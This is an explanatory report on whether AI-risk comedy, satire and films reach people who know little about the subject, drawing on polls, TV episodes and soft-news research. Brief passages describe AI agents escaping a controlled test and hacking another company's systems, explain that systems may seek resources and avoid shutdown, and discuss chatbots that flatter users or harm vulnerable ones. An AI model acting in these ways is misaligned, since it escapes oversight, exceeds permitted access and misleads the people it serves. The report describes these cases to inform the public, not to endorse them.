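# Fiction, satire and comedy about AI risk, and whether they reach people who know little about it

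## What counts as AI risk, satire and an uninformed audience?

Films, television comedy, satirical news programmes and online parodies are now one way the public hears warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), the technology that lets computers do tasks people normally do, such as writing text or making decisions. Researchers have studied this kind of entertainment for decades, but mostly when it is about politics or climate change and seldom when it is about AI. They disagree about how often it reaches people who were not already following an issue, and whether those people change their minds.

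In September 2026, a viewer who skips the news most days and has never read an article about AI might switch on a late-night comedy show because she likes the host. Between two jokes about politicians, she might hear the host say that the people who run the big AI companies are frightened of their own product and want the industry to slow down. The studio audience would laugh and the show would move on. Company leaders really were calling for a slowdown by then so that regulation could catch up, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

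### AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI, and the term covers dangers that have little in common. Some harms are already happening or close to happening, such as lost jobs, faked pictures and leaked personal data. Another danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately does damage with a system that does what they want, for instance by using it to break into a hospital's computers.

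Loss of control means that an AI system does damage nobody asked for and people cannot easily stop it. Engineers train a modern system by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check what aims it has learned. This matters little while the system only answers questions, but more once it can run programs and work for hours alone, because gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any aim. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. That was a small case, and the extreme one is human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than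 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. President Trump, by contrast, has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

### Fiction, comedy, satire and satirical news

Fiction tells a story about invented people and events. In *The Terminator* (1984), for example, a military computer network turns on humanity. Comedy is anything made chiefly for laughs, such as the sitcom *Friends*, which doesn't have much of a target. Satire criticises a target by making it look absurd. *Peeling The Onion* (2026), a study of readers of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, uses the literary critic Northrop Frye's definition of satire as "militant irony" with "moral standards". One article in the study is headlined "Scientists: Rich People, Poor People May Have Shared Common Ancestor". The satire works only on readers who notice that the rich are being treated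 as a separate species and object to it.

Satirical news is comedy about current events, as in *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver*. Soft news is a looser category that includes talk shows and entertainment programmes that cover public affairs only when these make a good story. The categories overlap. *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film about nuclear war, is fiction, comedy and satire at once. All of them contain entertainment-framed messages, which are messages about a public issue inside something people watch or read for enjoyment.

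### From the screen to the viewer's behaviour

The joke about frightened executives has to get through several steps before it changes anything, and some of the audience drops out at each.

| Step | The viewer's part | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | The show is on her screen | Ratings, ticket sales, view counts, surveys of viewing habits |
| Attended to | She listens instead of reading her phone | Eye tracking, questions about details straight afterwards |
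| Understood | She gathers that the executives fear their own systems | Asking people to state the point or name the target |
| Believed | She thinks the fear may be justified | Experiments that compare opinions with and without the message |
| Remembered | She still knows it next month | A second questionnaire days or weeks later |
| Acted on | She looks it up, or writes to a politician | Search records, signatures, donations; more often, stated intentions |

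A view count of ten million establishes only what is in the first row, and even there it doesn't show who was watching. Our viewer came across the news while looking for something else, which is called incidental exposure. But she also chose the programme, and because of such audience selection, its viewers differed from the general public before it began.

A story may hold attention through transportation, the state of being emotionally and imaginatively absorbed in it. Audiences misunderstand comedy more often than its writers might hope. The *Onion* researchers sorted their articles by whether they mocked an individual or an institution, but readers mostly did not see the difference, and 78 per cent of answers named an institution or social system as the target. A viewer who does get the point can still reject it by thinking up objections as she listens (counterarguing), or decide that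 it was only a joke and need not affect her opinion (message discounting).

Action is the effect least often observed directly. The US communications regulator received hundreds of thousands of comments after John Oliver's 2014 segment on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike. A less visible action would be starting to follow the issue in ordinary news, as the gateway hypothesis predicts.

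Losses at each step add up quickly. If half the remaining viewers got through each of the five steps after the first (an invented rate), about 31,000 out of a million viewers would end up doing something.

### How to read the studies

The *Onion* study contains both kinds of evidence that most of this field relies on. Researchers from Syracuse University, Montclair State University and the University of Illinois paid 399 American adults to read two articles each, and a computer randomly assigned each reader to harsh or mild satire. In a random experiment like this, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and sense of humour, so any difference afterwards is probably due to what they read. The study is also a forced-exposure experiment, because people read what the researchers gave them whether or not they would have chosen it.

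Readers who gave the articles higher ratings also felt more confident about challenging class inequality. The articles may have emboldened them, but 61 per cent of the sample called themselves liberal, and people who were already confident may have enjoyed the jokes more. Because all the readers got some kind of satire, there was no comparison group without it, and the study cannot show whether satire changed anyone's view of inequality.

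Then there is the matter of how big a difference is. Readers of harsh satire gave their second article 3.40 stars out of five on average, and readers of mild satire gave theirs 3.16. Whether a gap of 0.24 stars is large depends on how much readers differ anyway. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread, and here it was about 1.2 stars, which in a typical bell-shaped distribution would put about two-thirds of readers within 1.2 stars of the average. Dividing one by the other gives the effect size:

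(3.40 − 3.16) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.2 SD

Measuring effects in standard deviations (SDs) lets researchers compare a study that used star ratings with one that used a seven-point scale. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If half the public agreed with a statement, a shift of 0.2 SD would raise agreement to about 58 per cent, and a shift of 0.05 SD to 52 per cent.

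This result is shaky and is more useful as an arithmetic example than as evidence for harsh satire. The study had so few readers that the true effect could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.4 SD, and the difference appeared only for the second article, one of several comparisons.

### Low knowledge and low interest

An uninformed audience here means people who know little about an issue and do not seek out news about it. These two traits do not always occur together. A retired programmer may understand AI well and avoid every headline about it, while a teenager may watch AI videos all evening and get most of it wrong. People who know little but are interested will probably find the information sooner or later, even without comedy. For viewers who lack both knowledge and interest, an entertainment programme might be the only source.

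The best measure of knowledge is a factual quiz, but pollsters more often ask people to rate their own knowledge or say how much they have heard or read about a subject. To measure interest, they can ask how closely people follow the subject or record what they click on.

How informed the public appears depends a good deal on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found in February 2026 that 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, 48 per cent a little and 3 per cent nothing at all. A month later, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI. Only 14 per cent said a great deal and 31 per cent a good amount, while 34 per cent said just some and 19 per cent hardly anything. So nearly everyone had heard of AI, but about half felt they knew little about it. Neither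 question measured interest in AI. Pew's wording, "heard or read", may also miss what people learn from a screen, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) allowed for by asking what they had "heard, read, or seen".

### What Americans had heard and feared by October 2026

People can have heard of AI without having heard of AI risk. The closest measure of awareness of AI risk comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times reported that 69 per cent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and stricter oversight. The other 31 per cent or so had not, or gave no answer. The question combines awareness with interest, and people like to appear well informed, so the true share who missed the story is probably higher.

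Worry is widespread, though its size depends heavily on the wording of the question. In the same poll, 73 per cent feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos on 9–13 October asked which of several dangers were a "high risk". Hacking of secure computer systems was chosen by 73 per cent, the loss of many jobs by 65 per cent and human extinction by 33 per cent, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A month earlier, the polling firm Public First had used a graded scale for the risk that AI destroys humanity. It found that 17 per cent chose "almost certain", 20 per cent a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The share counted as worried could therefore be 17 per cent or 63 per cent, depending on which answers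 are included. The order of the fears varies less than their size. More Americans worry that people will use AI to harm others than that AI will harm people on its own, though most worry about both, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Much of this worry predates the summer's events. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI at 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 it was still 52 per cent. About two-thirds told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too fast. In late September, after the OpenAI incident and the calls for a slowdown, 64 per cent gave much the same answer in an Associated Press-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, which Boston 25 News reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing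 too fast*. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so there could have been a modest rise between the two surveys, but a large one seems unlikely.

Younger adults are both more aware of AI and more certain about its effects. In Pew's February survey, 61 per cent of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, against 36 per cent of those aged 65 and over, and 8 per cent were unsure what AI would do to society, against 21 per cent of the older group. Younger adults are also more pessimistic. In the October poll, 65 per cent of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 or more. The evidence on party differences is mixed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent and stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives, but the CBS pollsters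 saw no close link with partisanship.

Pew published no breakdown of awareness by education or news use, the traits that matter most here. Income is a rough proxy for education, and 44 per cent of poorer adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 60 per cent of richer ones. There is no similar proxy for news use, so we can't tell from these polls how worried people who avoid the news are.

Whether the United States still has a large uninformed audience depends on what "uninformed" means. Only 3 per cent of American adults have never heard of AI. In late September, however, about three in ten, or roughly 80 million people, had missed the year's main story about AI risk, and in March half the country felt they knew little about AI. Other countries may differ.

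Most of these people already have opinions about AI, however. Among adults who had heard only a little about AI, 41 per cent told Pew that it would be bad for society, about the same as the 39 per cent among those who had heard a lot. Only the tiny group who had heard nothing mostly lacked a view, and half of them were unsure. Some of the worry has come from films. About 8 per cent of Pew's respondents named robots or science fiction as the first thing that AI brought to mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who was uneasy about AI, told the Associated Press, "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody." He added that he had no way to control what was coming. People like Theusch do not need a comedy writer to tell them that AI could be dangerous, but they may not know which danger is likely, how it would come about, or what anyone could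 do.

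## What do popular films and comedy shows say about AI risk, and how many people see them?

The film that came to Ron Theusch's mind belongs to an old tradition of stories about machines that escape human control. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. A military computer in *WarGames* (1983) nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from the real thing, and one in *The Terminator* (1984) starts a war on purpose. Later films were quieter. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which outgrows him and leaves. The robot in *Ex Machina* (2014) charms a young programmer into letting her out, then leaves him locked in. The computer in *2001* illustrates loss of control fairly well. But these films spend little time on how a machine could acquire a dangerous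 aim by accident, and a viewer could easily conclude that the danger is a computer that turns evil.

Recent comedies are more about the people who own the machines. *Mountainhead* (2025), an HBO film by *Succession* creator Jesse Armstrong, follows four technology moguls spending a weekend at a mountain lodge. Meanwhile, people use AI tools on one mogul's social network to spread faked videos around the world, leading to riots and killings. The software does what its users ask, so the film shows misuse of AI. Most of the jokes are about the moguls, who start to consider taking over a few countries.

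### Chatbots that flatter and chatbots that harm

*South Park*, the animated series on the American cable channel Comedy Central, satirized chatbots in the August 2025 episode "Sickofancy". Randy Marsh, a cannabis farmer whose business is failing, asks ChatGPT for help, and it tells him that all his ideas are spectacular. Hit-Oase's *Der South Park fährt auf eine Ketamin -Bender*, a German-language recap, mentions a scheme to sell salads made from French fries, which the chatbot also calls exciting. Training can reward such flattery because people like hearing that they are right, a mild case of the training problem behind loss of control. The episode's jokes are about the flattery itself and about Silicon Valley founders, whose jargon and ketamine habit Randy soon picks up.

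John Oliver spent half an hour on AI chatbots on HBO's *Last Week Tonight* on 26 April 2026, covering harms that had already happened. Crooks and Liars' *John Oliver Goes All In On Attacking AI Chatbots* (2026) describes his examples of chatbots that became sexually explicit with young users or lacked safeguards when people brought up suicide. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, was facing several lawsuits after teenagers who had become intensely attached to its chatbots died by suicide. Another chatbot user came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he had created a new form of mathematics, according to The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots*.

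Oliver also blamed companies for rushing their products to market. He argued that whenever they promised to make a chatbot safer, they were admitting it had not been ready. He quoted Noam Shazeer of Character.AI, who had argued in 2023 that a company could release an AI friend very fast and need not wait five years to "solve all the problems". According to Landymore's *John Oliver Just Took the AI Industry Behind a Shed*, Oliver also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted unhealthy attachments to AI and expected society to work out the guardrails. The argument about rushed products also applies to loss of control, but the recaps don't report that Oliver made that connection.

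He finished by advising parents to ask their children which chatbots they use, and people prone to mental illness to treat the apps with extreme caution. He said that he would ideally have thrown the companies into a volcano in 1990, but that this was "not feasible".

### The executives and the president

Television shows brought up extinction more often as AI industry leaders talked about it. In April 2026, Bill Maher devoted a segment to "P(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that the technology ends in catastrophe. By September, calls to slow AI development had made the subject ordinary material for late-night comedy.

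Jon Stewart, who hosts *The Daily Show* on Mondays, discussed AI risk on 21 September. President Trump had announced an "AI Force" and, in the same post, promised not to hinder the AI industry in any way. Stewart asked how such a force would protect anyone from the industry's unchecked growth. He then played two clips of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the entertainment news site TheWrap reported. Lutnick told one interviewer that data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI) use no water and told another that they "suck water". After a news clip about Trump's investments in companies tied to the AI boom, Stewart concluded that "we're all going to die" because a man who was already a billionaire wanted one last shopping spree.

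His colleague Jordan Klepper took up the theme on 30 September, the day after Trump hosted the heads of the big AI companies at the White House. They had signed a "morally binding" agreement, and Klepper offered the phrase as proof that everyone was doomed. Welch (2026), in *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*, quotes him comparing the meeting to the Last Supper, "if everyone there believed they were the Son of God". Klepper's joke about the agreement makes a serious point about regulation, since no court will enforce an agreement that is only morally binding.

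Early in October Stewart made fun of executives who were trying to make human annihilation sound less frightening. He asked why the people building AI could not explain clearly why the public should want it, and then interviewed Muse, a chatbot made by Meta, which he introduced as totally cute and not at all sinister. He said he was much reassured, according to BroadwayWorld's *Jon Stewart Grills Meta's Muse AI Chatbot on THE DAILY SHOW*. A viewer of these three programmes would have heard that insiders fear a catastrophe and that the government is doing little about it, but the recaps don't mention how the catastrophe would happen.

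*Saturday Night Live* (SNL), the sketch show on the NBC network, parodied Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in its season premiere on 26 September. He was a character again on 14 November, when the show opened with a CIA official teaching him, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel how to tell a woman who is attracted to a technology billionaire from a foreign spy. The official's diagrams showed no overlap. When Thiel demanded one example of technology letting the country down, the official cited the previous day, when every plane in America was grounded, and the day before that, when Microsoft's email failed (TheWrap, 2026). The sketch uses spies mainly to joke that the men are unattractive, though spies are a real concern for AI companies because a stolen system comes without its owner's restrictions.

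### Data centres in *South Park*

*South Park* devoted two episodes of its 2026 season to electricity. In the first, on 30 September, billionaires drawn as walking penises build data centres behind the house of Butters, one of the schoolboys, and the power cuts interrupt his favourite programme. Butters calls an exterminator, who cannot help (Ray, 2026, *‘South Park’ Revives AI Deepfake Trump*). His parents tell him that AI is the future. In a darker scene, billionaires have bought the local television station, and AI writes flattering news about them for an empty studio (Bleeding Cool, 2026, *South Park S29E02*). Butters finally lures the newer billionaires into a giant vacuum cleaner by offering them a podcast.

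*South Park* came closest to an argument about AI policy in its season finale on 25 November. Power cuts stop the town from playing a new video game, and an angry crowd asks the mayor about rumours that data centres are to blame. She privately phones the billionaires she has a deal with and shouts, "Stop doing so much AI, what is wrong with you". When the crowd suggests Chinese cyberattacks instead, she agrees with relief, and the townspeople hunt for a spy at a massage parlour run by a Mr Kim, according to TheWrap's *'South Park' Lampoons 'GTA VI,' AI and Chinese Spies in Latest Episode*. The boys uncover the truth, but the mayor still keeps her deal because the country has to compete with China, according to Life.ru's *GTA VI против искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian summary of The Guardian's account.

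Opponents of a slowdown sincerely make the same argument as the mayor, but the writers give it to a character the audience has just watched lie. Cyberattacks, the danger that most worried Americans in the October poll, appear in the story only as a false alarm. So a viewer could come away more suspicious of the AI companies but less worried about cyberattacks, one of the likelier ways AI could do damage.

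### *Artificial* and the argument over its jokes

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*, a satirical drama about the rise of OpenAI, premiered at the New York Film Festival in early October and is due in cinemas on 25 December. Simon Rich, a former SNL writer, wrote the script. It follows Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist (played by Yura Borisov), from his student years in 2003. Sutskever hopes that AI will end hunger and disease, and discovers too late what his partners want from it. Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman as a charming man who avoids every confrontation, and Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk as a mostly comic character.

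Of all these works, *Artificial* deals most with loss of control. Its characters race against Google while discussing how to "align" their products with human values, which means making the systems' goals match people's. A former researcher warns Sutskever that AI could lead to human extinction or to machines ruling over people. The critic for Mother Jones, however, found that the film mentions such dangers and then drops them. Altman predicts that countries will fall and industries collapse, but the only specific harm the film deals with is AI's part in one person's suicide.

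The same critic thought the comedy made matters worse. The executives came across as goofy caricatures with the energy of an SNL sketch, so the long conversations about danger did not seem real. "Only being able to giggle at our tech overlords is not enough," the critic concludes. (The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) TheWrap's reviewer disagreed, calling the film "disarmingly funny" and praising the clarity of its message, though finding it sometimes too much like a lecture. The reviewer found the laughter uneasy because the men portrayed are alive and have more power now than in the story. TIME's critic also admired the film. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, calls it despairing but exhilarating.

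The critics disagree about what the film's audience needs. TheWrap's reviewer doubts that anyone still has to be told to be afraid, which fits the polls, and values a film that connects the fear to recognisable people. The Mother Jones critic wants viewers to learn what the harm would be and what culture produced it. That seems more useful to someone who is already vaguely worried, and by that standard the film's vagueness is a bigger fault than its jokes. Oliver's segment was both specific and full of jokes. None of the critics could observe how someone new to the subject would react, since most people at a festival screening about OpenAI have already heard of the company.

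### How much of the comedy explains loss of control?

Nine of ten of these works mock technology executives or billionaires. The ten are *Mountainhead*, *Artificial*, Oliver's segment, the three *Daily Show* programmes, the three *South Park* episodes and the SNL sketch about spies. The exception is Stewart's programme of 21 September, which mocks the president. Three of the ten deal with the electricity or water that data centres use, three make fun of a chatbot, and three refer plainly to the death of humanity. Maher's segment, which is not among the ten, also refers plainly to the death of humanity.

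No recap or review of the ten works mentions an explanation of how a system might acquire aims its makers did not choose, or why they might be unable to stop it. *Artificial* comes closest with its talk of alignment. The count is rough, because the ten works are a selection and recaps focus on punchlines, so they may leave out a sentence or two of explanation. But a few missed sentences would not reverse so large an imbalance.

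Comedies can easily portray an executive, who has a face, a voice and a record of contradictory statements, or a power cut, which most people have experienced. Loss of control is harder to portray because it can happen without a villain or a fool. The comedies are therefore better at showing viewers whom to distrust than what could go wrong, which is what the polls suggested people didn't know.

### How many people watched?

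The table gives the nearest audience figure for each work. Most of the figures are for a neighbouring episode, and a dash means the coverage of the work includes no figure.

| Work | Date | Risk or target | Nearest audience figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mountainhead* | May 2025 | Faked videos that set off violence | – | – |
| *South Park*, "Sickofancy" | 20 August 2025 | Chatbots that flatter | 6.2 million, for the episode before | Viewers on cable and streaming over three days |
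| Bill Maher on "P(doom)" | April 2026 | Catastrophe | – | – |
| *Last Week Tonight* | 26 April 2026 | Chatbots that harm vulnerable users | – | – |
| *The Daily Show*, three programmes | 21 September to early October 2026 | Weak regulation, water use, extinction | – | – |
| SNL, Amodei parody | 26 September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Below 5.2 million | Same-day viewers on television and streaming |
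| *South Park*, first data-centre episode | 30 September 2026 | Power cuts, billionaires who own the news | 4.2 million, for the season premiere | US viewers on cable and streaming over three days |
| *Artificial* | Festival in October, cinemas on 25 December 2026 | Reckless executives, extinction, suicide | None before release | Tickets, once it opens |
| SNL, executives and spies | 14 November 2026 | Gullible executives | 5.6 million, for the week before | Same-day viewers on television and streaming |
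| *South Park*, second data-centre episode | 25 November 2026 | Power cuts, official lies | 385,000, for the episode before | Viewers on cable only |

The 5.6 million figure comes from NBC and is the audience for the 7 November episode of SNL, the show's largest in two years, according to TheWrap's *'SNL' Hits 2-Year Viewership High With Druski and The Strokes Episode*. It covers people who watched on NBC or its streaming service Peacock, live or later the same day, according to Bleeding Cool's *SNL Cold Open Schools Billionaire Tech Bros; Bowen Yang Returns* (2026). The Amodei parody aired six weeks earlier, in the season premiere. NBC reported 5.2 million viewers for the 31 October episode, the highest figure of the season to that point, in a press release reproduced in The Futon Critic's *"Saturday Night Live" Hits Season High with Host Inde Navarrette* (2026). The premiere must therefore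 have drawn fewer.

AI had little to do with the record. The host on 7 November was Druski, a comedian with a large online following, and it was election season. Just before the show, NBC had also broadcast a college football game that averaged 9.1 million viewers, according to The Source's *Druski’s SNL Debut Scores Biggest Audience in Two Years* (2026). AI sketches do not seem to be among SNL's most popular. Over the summer, the show published lists of its most-watched online clips from the 2025–26 season, reprinted in Bleeding Cool's *SNL 52 Kicks Off Sept. 26th; Jalen Brunson, Inde Navarrette & More*. None of the 50 titles mentions AI, though some of the sketches may have touched on it.

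Viewing figures for a single episode can vary severalfold depending on whether streaming is counted. An August 2025 episode of *South Park* had 1.56 million viewers within three days on Comedy Central alone, but 6.2 million once the streaming service Paramount+ was included, according to TheWrap's *'South Park' Season 27, Episode 2 Ratings Grow From Premiere*. The 2026 season premiere drew 4.2 million American viewers across Comedy Central and Paramount+, according to TheWrap's *'South Park' Season 29 Premiere Ratings Rise 33% from Last Year*. The fifth episode averaged 385,000 on Comedy Central alone, according to Matthews (2026) in *SNL S52 viewership breakdown, NFL Week 10, and more!*. Interest may have fallen during the autumn, but the elevenfold gap cannot show by how much, because the second figure leaves out streaming.

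Online views are even harder to interpret. SNL's videos got 424 million views around the November episode, but a view often lasts only a few seconds, and one person anywhere in the world can account for dozens. The total also covers all the clips on five social networks, so the share from any sketch about AI is unknown.

Ordinary late-night shows have smaller audiences than SNL. In the week of 21 September, when Stewart joked about the AI Force, Jimmy Kimmel's programme on ABC averaged 2.29 million same-day viewers and Jimmy Fallon's on NBC averaged 1.3 million, according to OK!'s *Jimmy Kimmel's Ratings Lead Challenges the Idea That Political Comedy Scares Viewers* (2026).

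Ratings companies count viewers without testing what they know, so these totals give only an upper limit on how many uninformed people watched. For example, a sketch explaining AI risk might have 5.6 million viewers, about 2 per cent of American adults. If all of them had missed the news about the calls for a slowdown, the sketch would have reached 7 per cent of the roughly 80 million adults who missed it. If the audience resembled the public, about 1.7 million viewers would have been new to the story. If only one viewer in ten had missed the news, the figure would be 560,000.

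Researchers also can't count the viewers who were new to the subject by adding up the audiences of several shows, because the same person may well watch Stewart on Monday and SNL on Saturday. They have to ask viewers what else they watch and what they already knew.

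## Does satirical news reach people who do not follow the news?

For more than twenty years, researchers have asked people what they watch and what they know about public affairs. They have tested whether entertainment informs people who would otherwise hear nothing, and whether those people then start to follow ordinary news, which is called the gateway hypothesis. A comedy show could do the first without the second. A viewer who hears a joke about frightened AI executives has learned something, even if she continues to avoid the news. The studies are about wars, scandals and elections, so applying their findings to AI risk is an inference.

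### News as a by-product

The first claim comes mainly from Matthew Baum, a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Soft News Goes to War* (2003), he tried to explain why Americans said they cared less about foreign affairs after the Cold War, yet paid more attention to their country's foreign crises.

His explanation was that they picked up the news while looking for entertainment. In *War and Entertainment*, the book's opening chapter, he assumes only that people have goals, which may be as simple as having a laugh, and that they know what they like. An hour spent on one programme is an hour they cannot spend on another. So a person pays attention to a piece of information if

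benefit to her > cost to her

and the main cost of watching the news is the more enjoyable programme she misses.

Suppose a viewer would get 2 points of satisfaction from the evening news and 5 from a talk show on another channel (the numbers are invented). She therefore watches the talk show. If the host spends five minutes on a missile strike and keeps her amused, she learns about the strike without giving up any enjoyment. But she would still get only 2 points from the news, so she will skip it again tomorrow.

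Baum therefore expected soft news to draw people's attention to a few stories rather than increase their general appetite for politics, because entertainment programmes tend to cover stories that can be told as human drama. He lists several features of such stories, including violence, heroism, scandal and an easily identifiable villain. Wars usually have several of these features, which debates in Congress seldom have.

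His main example is from August 1998. Three days after President Clinton testified about his alleged affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern, the United States fired cruise missiles at suspected terrorist sites in Afghanistan and Sudan. *Entertainment Tonight*, a celebrity news programme, led with the strikes that evening, and late-night comedians talked about them at length. Almost three-quarters of Americans had heard about the strikes by that night, before the morning newspapers came out. The next day, 79 per cent said they had followed the story very or fairly closely. Many of these people must have heard about it from ordinary television news, so the example shows only that soft news could have reached the rest.

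Baum (2002), in *Sex, Lies, and War*, tested the idea statistically by comparing people's media habits with the attention they paid to several foreign crises and to other issues, some suited to soft news and some not. Soft news seemed to attract politically uninvolved Americans to the crises and to issues with similar features. For these stories, the gap in attention between people who follow politics and people who don't became smaller. However, people reported their own attention and may have overstated it.

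Soft news also covered the strikes differently from the evening newscasts. *Wag the Dog*, a film released shortly before the strikes, is about a president who fakes a war to distract the public from a sex scandal. Baum read transcripts from twelve soft-news programmes and found that 35 of their 46 stories about the strikes compared them to the film's plot. On the three main evening newscasts, 11 of 69 stories mentioned the film or Lewinsky. In one survey, 60 per cent of people who had not finished high school thought Clinton's troubles had influenced his decision a great deal, compared with 31 per cent of people with degrees. Soft news may explain some of this difference, since less educated people watch more of it, but they may also have been more suspicious of Clinton to begin with.

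Baum's article *Circling the Wagons* reports a similar pattern in opinions about the war in Bosnia. Among the least attentive Americans, those who consumed more soft news were more opposed to an active American policy there. The pattern did not appear among more attentive people. Baum attributes it to the style of soft news, which he says encourages distrust of involvement abroad.

### Is AI risk dramatic enough?

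Some AI risks have the features on Baum's list. The chatbot lawsuits have victims and a company to blame, and a criminal who used AI to shut down a hospital would be an obvious villain. The break-in by OpenAI's agents had a crime and a victim, but the culprits were computer programs. Loss of control may have no villain, and is closer to a debate in Congress than to a missile strike.

If Baum is right about how producers choose what to cover, comedy will cover AI risk mainly through its scandals. The jokes about executives and the president in autumn 2026 fit that prediction. Similarly, inattentive viewers in 1998 heard more about Clinton's motives than about terrorism.

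Baum's theory also works best for what he calls water-cooler events, stories that everyone at work is suddenly talking about. The calls for a slowdown, which most Americans said they had followed, came close to being one. Warnings about AI that come when fewer people are talking about it are less likely to reach people who avoid the news.

### Who likes soft news, and what do they know?

In *Any Good News in Soft News?*, Markus Prior (2003) questioned how large the soft-news audience was and whether it learned anything. Baum had observed that *Entertainment Tonight* and Oprah Winfrey's talk show each drew about as many households as a major network's evening news. Prior replied that the three network newscasts aired at the same time in most places, so their audiences could be added together, making about 19.5 million households. The soft-news programmes aired at different hours, so the same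 6 million households might have been watching several of them.

Prior lists ratings for five soft-news programmes in 1999. Nobody knew how much their audiences overlapped, so the programmes together could have reached anywhere from about 6.5 million households, with complete overlap, to 23.3 million, with none. The lower figure is a third of the newscasts' total, and the higher figure exceeds that total.

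In February and March 2002, Prior also asked a randomly selected sample of 2,358 Americans to rank eight kinds of news by how much they liked them. Only 5 per cent put talk shows or "infotainment" programmes (celebrity and lifestyle news) first. Thirty per cent put at least one of them in their top three, compared with 79 per cent for local television news. About a third disliked talk shows or infotainment.

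The people who liked soft news were mostly those Baum described, who enjoyed television as entertainment and cared little for news. People whose top choice was infotainment or talk shows watched about half an hour of news a day, compared with 77 minutes for those who preferred national television news.

Prior then asked everyone eleven factual questions. He made some as soft as he could, such as which charge President Bush's daughter Jenna had been arrested on (underage drinking). The table shows how many questions in each group people were significantly more likely to answer correctly if they ranked a format higher, after Prior adjusted for education, interest in politics and some other differences.

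| Preferred format | Political scandals (4 questions) | War on terrorism (3 questions) | Government and policy (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National television news | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Newspapers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Talk shows | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Infotainment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Local television news | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fans of infotainment did very badly, succeeding only on a question about a congressman's alleged affair with a flight attendant. Fans of national television news knew more than they did, even about the scandals. Local news appealed to much the same people as soft news, and its fans did significantly worse than others on two of the policy questions.

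Prior concluded that there was very little evidence of learning from soft news, which seems to slightly understate his results for talk shows. They had significant results on four of eleven questions, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty, and did slightly better than newspapers on the policy questions. Talk shows are also the closest of his categories to satirical news, since one of his examples was the late-night host David Letterman. But the other was Oprah, and he suspected that some people were thinking of serious political interview programmes.

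A more basic limitation is that Prior asked people which formats they liked rather than how much they watched, because people are bad at remembering the latter. Someone can like talk shows but rarely watch them, which would make the survey understate how much viewers learn. Prior also questioned people only once, so they may have known the answers before they watched the programmes.

### What counts as learning?

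In *Soft News and Political Knowledge*, Baum (2003) defended his estimate that the audience for soft news might rival that for ordinary news. He also objected to the quiz, arguing that remembering facts for months is a very demanding definition of learning and that soft news could inform people even if they didn't remember the facts that long.

His argument draws on a psychological theory that people keep a running score of how they feel about a politician and forget the facts that went into it. A viewer might hear about a senator's broken promise, think a little less of the senator, and be unable to name the promise a month later. She would fail Prior's quiz even though the programme had given her a reason to change her opinion. Baum presented evidence that soft news influenced the attitudes of inattentive people, and that in some contexts it was associated with more factual knowledge.

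In *The Oprah Effect*, Baum and Jamison (2006) tested whether people voted for the candidate who best matched their own stated preferences. This is a stricter test than whether their opinions changed, because an opinion can change without improving. In a national survey about the 2000 presidential election, people who paid little attention to politics were more likely to pick the matching candidate if they watched daytime talk shows. This is the best evidence that soft news can be useful to an uninformed audience, but it is a correlation, and the talk-show viewers may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed.

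Voters may be able to choose between two candidates on a general impression, but people who are already uneasy about AI need facts more than another impression. Prior's quiz is therefore the more relevant test for AI, even if it was too strict for elections.

### Do comedy viewers turn to the news?

The gateway hypothesis adds a step to Baum's model. Myers and Hmielowski (2021), in *Laugh, but Don’t Seek*, give the example of someone who has never heard of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. From *The Daily Show* she learns that it lets young people stay on their parents' insurance until they are 26. When CNN later reports on the law, following the report takes her less effort, so she watches more news.

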